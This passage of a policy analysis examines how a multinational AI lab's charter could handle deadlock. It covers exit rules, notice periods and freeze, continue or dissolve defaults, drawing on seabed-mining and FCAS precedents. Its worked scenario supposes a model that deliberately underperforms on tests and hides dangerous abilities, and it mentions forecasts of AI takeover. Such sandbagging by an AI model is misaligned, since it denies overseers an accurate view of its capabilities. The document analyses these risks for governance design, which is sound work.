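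Nauru had acted on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025. But in April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and within days the company applied to the United States, which has never joined the Authority.

The Metals Company should get a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups are suing the government, which they say advanced the exploration application without publishing the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in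 Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that at least one other firm has cleared an early stage of the same process. In the opinion piece *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, James (2026) objects that the United States is letting companies bypass UN protections.

No member state has left over the mining code. A contractor did turn to the United States, which is outside the agreement, almost four years after Nauru's request. The deadlock gave the contractor a reason to look elsewhere, but it moved only when Washington offered a faster route. The American government wants the minerals for its own industries, and the missing code was at most an excuse for making that offer.

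A joint AI lab that hired a company to do its training could lose that company in the same way. If the members froze training for a year, a government outside the lab could offer the company's engineers a data centre and a permit. If they accepted, the charter would still bind every member, but the lab would have nobody to run it.

### The Franco-German fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a fighter jet linked to drones and sensors by a shared data network, the "combat cloud". The latest cost estimate was €80 billion to €100 billion, according to Euronews (2026). Berlin and Paris abandoned the fighter on 8 June 2026.

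The French manufacturer Dassault was supposed to lead the work on the jet but needed the agreement of both the German and Spanish branches of Airbus. Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, finds that this requirement paralysed decisions. In 2022, governments had to force a compromise. In spring 2025 Dassault reportedly demanded 80% of the work, which it denies. The governments then promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one, and another attempt failed in April 2026, according to RUSI's *FCAS*.

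The members also wanted different aircraft. France needs a jet that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needs neither. Chancellor Merz said the project could not continue unless the two countries resolved this (DW). Archambault blames the governments for leaving such questions open for nine years, although France's requirements were known at the start.

France had a national alternative. Dassault's chief executive had said that the company was willing to build a national version. France had taken this route before, when it pulled out of the Eurofighter project and developed the Rafale, according to Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026). Two days after the cancellation, the French armed forces minister told the Senate that France could build its own fighter by 2040 and would use what it had already invested, according to Boursorama's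 *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf* (2026). Lausson (2026), in *Successeur du Rafale*, reports that France plans to start the prototype phase in 2027 and develop the production aircraft from 2029. Archambault considers the 2040 date nearly impossible.

Germany had no such plan ready. Airbus and seven other companies formed an alliance within days to propose a new jet (Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). But the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, says German industry can't manage the project alone. The government expects to choose by the end of March 2027 between an Airbus-led project with European partners and the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are already developing (dpa-AFX's *Pistorius*, 2026). In October, Britain offered to work with Germany, and Pistorius has been exploring the terms with all three countries (onvista's *Pistorius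 will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation*, 2026).

The deadlock probably played a different role in each country. Germany left even though it had no better alternative, which suggests that the deadlock had destroyed most of the project's value to it. Dassault had wanted control from early on, so in its case the deadlock looks more like an excuse. Only France has clearly gone back to a national programme, since both German options involve other countries.

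The deadlock also held up companies that were working well together. The French and German engine makers had divided their work in advance and cooperated through a joint venture, but they needed details of the aircraft to go further. Archambault reports that contracts for the engine, sensors and combat cloud had expired or were about to. Merz wants to continue the parts other than the jet, which Archambault thinks would require new goals and possibly new teams.

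### Members that sat out a deadlock

Four well-known disputes are a poor guide to how often deadlock breaks up a partnership, because members that leave get more press coverage than members that wait. Several organisations have survived long deadlocks.

All 57 OSCE states stayed through more than four years without an agreed budget. The ITER partners disagreed over a site for 18 months, and the European Union talked of going ahead without Japan, but nobody left. In the "empty chair" crisis of 1965, France boycotted the European Community's main decision-making body over farm finance and majority voting, then returned after seven months. France benefited greatly from the farm policy, so it would have lost a great deal by leaving.

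The longest deadlock is at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. They have not completed a treaty there since the 1996 talks on a nuclear test ban, when India blocked the text. The members stayed in the Conference but took the test ban to the UN General Assembly, and many of them negotiated a ban on landmines in a separate process the following year.

These cases fit the exit condition reasonably well. Membership kept most of its value during the deadlock because the organisation did other useful things, cost little, or left its members free to act outside it. Members of a joint AI lab might have none of these reasons to wait out a deadlock. A training run is the lab's main product and costs billions of dollars, and the charter would probably forbid members from training frontier models on their own.

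### How fast a former member could rebuild

A state leaving an AI lab could recall the researchers it had sent and hire others from the lab. They would remember which training methods had worked and which had failed. If the lab had not divided the encryption keys among its members, the state might also take the model weights.

The state would then need computers. Finke cites data showing that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one (a gigawatt is the output of a large power station) will take 12 months. The next table adds the time for a 90-day training run. Its figures apply only if the state can get chips, electricity and staff without delay, so most states would take longer.

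| What the state has on the day it leaves | Time to a finished model |
|---|---|
| A data centre and a copy of the day-45 checkpoint | 1.5 months |
| A data centre but no weights | 3 months |
| No data centre, building at the record pace | 7 months |
| No data centre, building at gigawatt scale | 15 months |

Even the longest of these is less than a quarter of the time Britain needed for its bomb. The state might not have to start from scratch, either, because some developers let anyone download their models' weights. If the best of these models is three months behind the best closed ones, and the joint lab is level with the closed ones, then on the day it left, a former member could download a model almost as good as the lab's. It would still lack the code, data and experience needed to train a successor, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

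On the same assumption, the lab would quickly lose its lead if a deadlock stopped its training while outside companies continued theirs. After about three months, anyone might be able to download a model as good as the lab's. For a member that had joined for the lead, the project could then lose far more than 10% of its value each month. This would not happen if the members had also stopped frontier training everywhere else.

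Members could shorten the wait further by preparing to leave. RUSI reported that Airbus and Dassault were openly discussing other fighters while their governments were still trying to save the joint one. Suppose A quietly builds a data centre as insurance, which raises the value of leaving from 60 points to 80. At a loss of 5% a month, A now leaves after five months instead of ten. B may notice and start building its own data centre, and both then have less reason to compromise.

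Which state leaves depends on the default, and a default that stops training tends to drive out the members most eager to train. If the day-45 dispute stops the run, A and B have a reason to leave, because they want a finished model and can train one elsewhere. If the run continues, C has a reason to leave, but it would lose its vote and its access to the test results. C would start a national programme only if it wanted its own model, and a state that fears the technology has little reason to want one.

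The host, A, can leave most easily because it may keep the data centre. If C leaves, the lab loses a third of its budget.

### Notice periods, forfeits and chips

A charter can make leaving slower or more expensive. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a treaty that limits AI. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty starts building a data centre for frontier training. The fastest build so far took four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements.

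In a joint lab, four months' notice would give the other members time to change the keys, check the transfer records and make a better offer. But a state that started building on the day it gave notice could, at the record pace, have its own data centre ready on the day it left. The notice period would constrain C more than A. If C gave notice on day 45, it would remain a member until about day 165 and share responsibility for a model finished 75 days earlier.

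Notice periods have another weakness if a member can suspend its notice and later resume it where it stopped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would be out the next day, arguing that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A lab's charter should require a member that suspends its notice to serve the full period if it later decides to leave.

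Forfeiture discourages leaving more directly. If a departing member loses rights worth 20 points, leaving is worth 40 instead of 60. If the value of staying falls by 5% a month, the member then stays for 18 months rather than ten. That could mean eight more months of deadlock, in which a member that no longer believes in the lab still casts its veto. The remaining members might also prolong a dispute to collect the forfeited share. The charter could remove this incentive by requiring the share to be paid into a fund for safety research outside the lab.

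Cutting off a former member's chips would hurt it more than a fine. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining any international AI scheme, and points out that many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies. Comparable nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. The threat would be strong against C if it made no chips and owned few, but weak against a host that already had a full data centre, or against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. It might also fail to stop a determined state. Chinese developers, for example, trained DeepSeek-R1 after the United States had restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China.

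All of these measures make joining less attractive. Suppose a working lab is worth 100 points to C and staying out is worth 60. If the lab deadlocks, C gets 50 points by leaving freely (60 minus what it lost while waiting), 30 if it has to forfeit 20 points, and 20 if it can't leave at all. C should join only if

chance of deadlock < 40 ÷ (100 − what C gets after a deadlock)

With free exit, C joins if it thinks the chance of deadlock is below 80%. That limit falls to 57% with the forfeit and to 50% with no exit. The last two rules could easily deter a government that expects its partners to quarrel.

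Finke expects the same of treaties that limit AI. Governments' views of AI may change quickly, so they will want a plausible way out, and a state that feels trapped is more likely to break the rules. A lab member that feels trapped could secretly start a national programme without leaving, much as Wahaha's chairman built parallel companies beside the venture with Danone. If it left openly, the other members could at least prepare.

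A charter could let a member leave without letting it take the model. C could leave on four months' notice, take its own staff and get a refund for its share of the machines, while the weights stayed under divided keys that no single state could use alone. C would then lose little by joining. The same terms would restrain A only if enough of the keys and machines were outside its territory before the first run began.

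## Should a deadlocked lab keep training, freeze or dissolve?

If talks and outside rulings have failed and no member has left, the charter's default determines what the lab does next. No single default suits everything a lab does. Few governments would want a dispute over training to stop the guards' pay or put the model weights on the public internet. The default for the current training run is hard to choose because the best one depends on how dangerous the model is, how close the lab's rivals are, and what the members are really arguing about.

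### Continue

Under a "continue" default, no single member can stop the project. C could not halt a $2.8 billion run over steel tariffs, and outside companies would not catch up each time the members quarrelled. Amodei (2026), who runs the American AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument about the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants AI development to slow down but calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

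Stopping could also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", meaning years of scarce funding. This is untested because the industry has never paused. But a joint lab could have a similar problem if a member state's parliament saw idle machines and cut next year's contribution.

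Under this default, A, which wants to continue, has no need to compromise. It can keep talking until the model is finished. The founders could reduce this problem by letting the default cover only the run the members have already approved. A would then get this model but need C's vote for the next one, which gives it a reason to treat C well.

That works only if the next vote still matters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to fully replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). If the half-trained model were that capable, A might not need its partners for much longer.

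### Freeze

The argument for a freeze is that the lab can recover from a delay but not from a disaster. Engineers can resume a paused run from its checkpoint, but nobody can reliably recover stolen copies of a dangerous model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that a driver who can't see the edge should stop the car, and that Amodei is proposing only to drive a little slower.

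A freeze has two serious drawbacks. It gives every member a veto, including one concerned only with an unrelated issue such as steel, and rivals keep training in the meantime. A badly run freeze could even increase the danger. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of a plan for a slowdown led by the United States and China, warns that governments could use up their political will and their lead without making AI any safer. It also warns that they might accumulate chips during the slowdown, creating "dry tinder" that would make AI advance faster if the deal collapsed.

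The same author still prefers a crude slowdown to none, putting the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude one and 20% without one. These are one person's guesses, but if they are right, what people do during a freeze matters at least as much as having one.

A charter can weaken the veto by requiring an independent panel to find the complaint plausible and by setting an end date for the freeze. It can do much less about rivals, because they haven't signed it.

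### Dissolve

If every member would lose from a break-up, the threat of one gives them all a reason to settle. Dissolution also frees members from their commitments. C could stop paying for a project it thinks is dangerous, and B would no longer have to keep its promise to train only through the joint lab, which has stopped working.

But dissolving the lab could leave three competing states with copies of the same alarming model. Even if the members locked the weights away, state A could train a new model if it kept the machines.

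AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in case its Plan A collapses. Plan A is a deal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could easily defend data centres so close to the other's territory. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Each would then rely on a smaller stock of chips, the "cold storage", sized in proportion to its strength before the deal.

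Destroying the machines used for training would make dissolution much less dangerous, provided that governments really did it and had no hidden machines. A three-state lab could try a milder measure, spreading its machines among the members so that none could quickly finish a training run alone.

### What a six-week pause costs

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" because American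 frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Both descriptions can be right, because Amodei is counting the time that one company loses on one model, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Anthropic's research has not stopped. Its researchers can keep testing ideas with the help of existing models and use what they learn in the run that starts in January.

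A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows how this works. The speed of progress in AI software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. The date of the next big training run does not appear in it. If a delay freed enough machines to raise C by half, research would go 1.5^0.45 ≈ 1.2 times as fast, a gain of 20%. Halving C would slow research by about 27%. Limits on computing for research therefore seem a more direct way to slow progress than delaying one run, and both Tadepalli and Lifland favour them.

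Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's own model, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
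|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

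The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model. The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one.

If a joint lab's members had banned frontier training everywhere else, a pause by the lab would delay everyone, and no rival would overtake it. If Anthropic paused alone, its competitors might still reach the same capabilities on schedule and overtake it. Forethought counts the "breathing space" that a monopoly allows among its main benefits, and thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

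A lab with a monopoly could pause without a rival overtaking it, but the pause would slow AI down only if it covered experiments as well as training runs. If the lab delayed one run and let all other research continue, its next model could make up much of the lost time, just as Anthropic's could. On day 45, however, C may only want to know whether this model hides its capabilities. A pause long enough to find out would be useful even if it didn't change when dangerous AI arrives.

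### What the choice depends on

A 70-day freeze would cost the lab up to $2.2 billion, which is little if the danger is real. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, the freeze would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by 0.02 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,600. The members would struggle to agree on how much a freeze lowers the risk, though, because experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than 0.02 points.

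In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. These views are compatible, since METR was judging existing models and Christiano is looking ahead. In a deadlock, A could quote METR and C could quote Christiano.

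Setting a numerical threshold in advance may not end the argument. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company crosses when overall progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, while Tadepalli calculates less than half. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says she thinks Anthropic already has.

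Outsiders would have even more trouble judging. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. The problem may be getting worse, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. C could therefore have honest doubts after an expert panel had ruled against it, especially if it had not seen all the evidence.

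The distance to outside rivals limits how long a freeze can last. That distance depends on who has agreed to stop.

| Who freezes | Time before an outsider catches up |
|---|---|
| One American company | A few months at most |
| All American companies | About six months (Scher and colleagues), or 6 to 12 (Amodei) |
| The United States and China | Probably a couple of years (Scher and colleagues) |
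| Every country able to train frontier models | No limit, unless someone cheats |

Freezing a lab that was already behind outside companies would do little for the world's safety if others had released models as capable as its own. The lab would also fall further behind.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses rough numbers to explain why a cautious company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if the cautious developer goes ahead quickly, but only a 60% chance if a careless rival does. Now suppose, to extend the example, that a freeze would raise the cautious developer's figure to 90% but has a chance q of letting the rival finish first. The freeze is better if

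90 × (1 − q) + 60 × q > 80

which is true when q is less than one third. With a monopoly, q is zero and the freeze wins easily. If a rival is three months behind and the freeze may last six, q could be far above a third.

Members must also be able to check that a freeze is being followed. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too. Each member of a joint lab could check the lab's own machines by keeping staff in the data centre, but checking that A is not training a model at home is much harder.

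Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, are optimistic about monitoring. They report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. They are describing what governments could build, whereas 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that the world still lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Finke assumes that an early agreement would have to work without equipment for halting another state's training, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

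Even a well-monitored deal might not last. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 7% a year. The author separately puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20%.

Finally, member states that appear to disagree about safety may actually disagree about shares. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it in second place permanently. A government facing that prospect could oppose or demand a pause because of how it would affect the ranking.

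In a dispute over shares, the lab should usually finish the run and hold the disputed income in a separate account until the members settle. That wouldn't help C in a dispute over safety. Since A and B can't know C's motives, the charter could forbid changes to the members' shares during a safety freeze, so that a holdout would gain nothing by calling for one. The members would also have to wait until the freeze ended to trade money for consent.

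### A default for each type of decision

The members can choose a different default for each activity. The following set assumes that the lab is at or near the frontier.

| Decision | Default in a deadlock | Main reason | How defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current run | Pause for a fixed period, to investigate | The checkpoint preserves the work | Depends on all four questions above |
| Next run | Do not start without a new vote | The members have not yet spent most of the money | Fairly widely, but weaker if rivals are close |
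| Internal use of a new model | Testing only, for at least 60 days | The model could speed up work on its successor | Depends on danger and rivals |
| Deployment | Keep old models in service and hold back new ones | Existing users rely on the old ones | Widely, unless an old model proves dangerous |
| Weight release | Do not release | Nobody can recall the copies | Widely |
| Security | Continue, with extra money if threats grow | Thieves will not wait for a vote | Widely |
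| Safety research | Continue on isolated machines | It may settle the dispute | Widely, if members can define it |
| Salaries | Continue for up to a year | The lab needs its staff under any outcome | Widely |

Among the widely defensible entries, safety research needs the most careful drafting, because a study of how a model hides its abilities can also teach researchers to build a better model. In *Five counterintuitive insights*, the crude slowdown does badly partly because regulators cannot tell safety research from capabilities research, so they restrict both. The lab's standing panel could approve a list of experiments before the first run and rule on additions within days.

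For the current run, a freeze is the better default if the model would be among the most capable in the world, the lab's lead is longer than the freeze, and the members can check that nobody is training elsewhere. Continuing makes more sense if the lab is a year behind and the test shows a fault already common in public models. A lab near the frontier with close rivals has no easy choice. It would have to keep its freezes short and use them to run tests it had prepared in advance.

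### The dispute from day 45 to day 180

Suppose the lab has the standing panel and the 2% limit on deliberate underperformance described earlier. C complains on day 45, engineers pause the run, and on day 55 the panel measures 1.9% and passes the model. C still objects. Ministers then have ten days to settle the dispute, and heads of government have ten more.

Suppose also that the lab's researchers need until day 115 to find out why the model underperforms, and that all the machines are in A. Each case has the same escalation timetable but a different default.

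| Day | Stage | Continue | Freeze | Dissolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | C complains | Run pauses | Run pauses | Run pauses |
| 55 | Panel passes the model | Run resumes | Run stays paused | Run stays paused |
| 65 | Ministers fail to agree | 35 days of training left | Still paused | Still paused |
| 75 | Leaders fail to agree | 25 days of training left | Freeze has no end date | Lab closes |
| 100 | | Model finished | Idle time has cost up to $1.7 billion | A is training alone |
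| 115 | Researchers could explain the test | They do, 15 days after the run ends | They do, and members can vote again | The team has broken up |
| 180 | | Model may be helping to build its successor | Model finished on day 160, or still frozen | A has its own finished model |

The "continue" design breaks down on day 100, when C can no longer stop the run and its partners don't yet know why the model failed some of its tests. If the researchers find a harmless cause, A and B have their model 60 days earlier than they would have under a freeze. If they find that the model was hiding dangerous abilities, A may already have used it for two weeks to design the next one.

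A 60-day waiting period, running until day 160, would help. The explanation would arrive 45 days before the period ended, so the members could still withhold the model if the news was bad. The waiting period would not protect them from theft of the weights, or from a model capable enough to cause harm during training or testing.

The freeze works well until day 115 if C is honest. If the cause is harmless, C votes to resume and the run finishes on day 160. If the model was hiding dangerous abilities, the lab has avoided finishing it and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. But if C is a holdout, it will find another reason to object, and the freeze will no longer work.

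By day 180 the idle machines could have cost $4.2 billion, one and a half times the price of the whole run. At the rates of progress given earlier, outside developers would need 23% to 48% less computation than on day 45 to train an equally good model. If A had given four months' notice on day 60, it could also start training alone on day 180.

The founders could prevent an endless freeze by ending it on day 115 unless two of the three states vote to extend it. C would get 70 days of investigation, at a cost of up to $2.2 billion, but could not prolong the freeze alone. However, A and B could then resume training the model even if the researchers still did not understand it.

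The dissolution design fails as soon as the lab closes on day 75. If each state receives a copy of the checkpoint, A can finish the model on day 120. If the members destroy the checkpoint, A can train a similar model from scratch by day 165. Either way, C has no vote, no panel to complain to and no access to the test results. C can foresee this on day 74, so the threat of dissolution puts pressure on C but very little on the state that owns the building.

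If half of the machines were outside A and the other states switched them off, A would need about 180 days to train from scratch and would not finish until day 255. This would give the members more time to negotiate a new agreement, unless A had already bought replacement machines.
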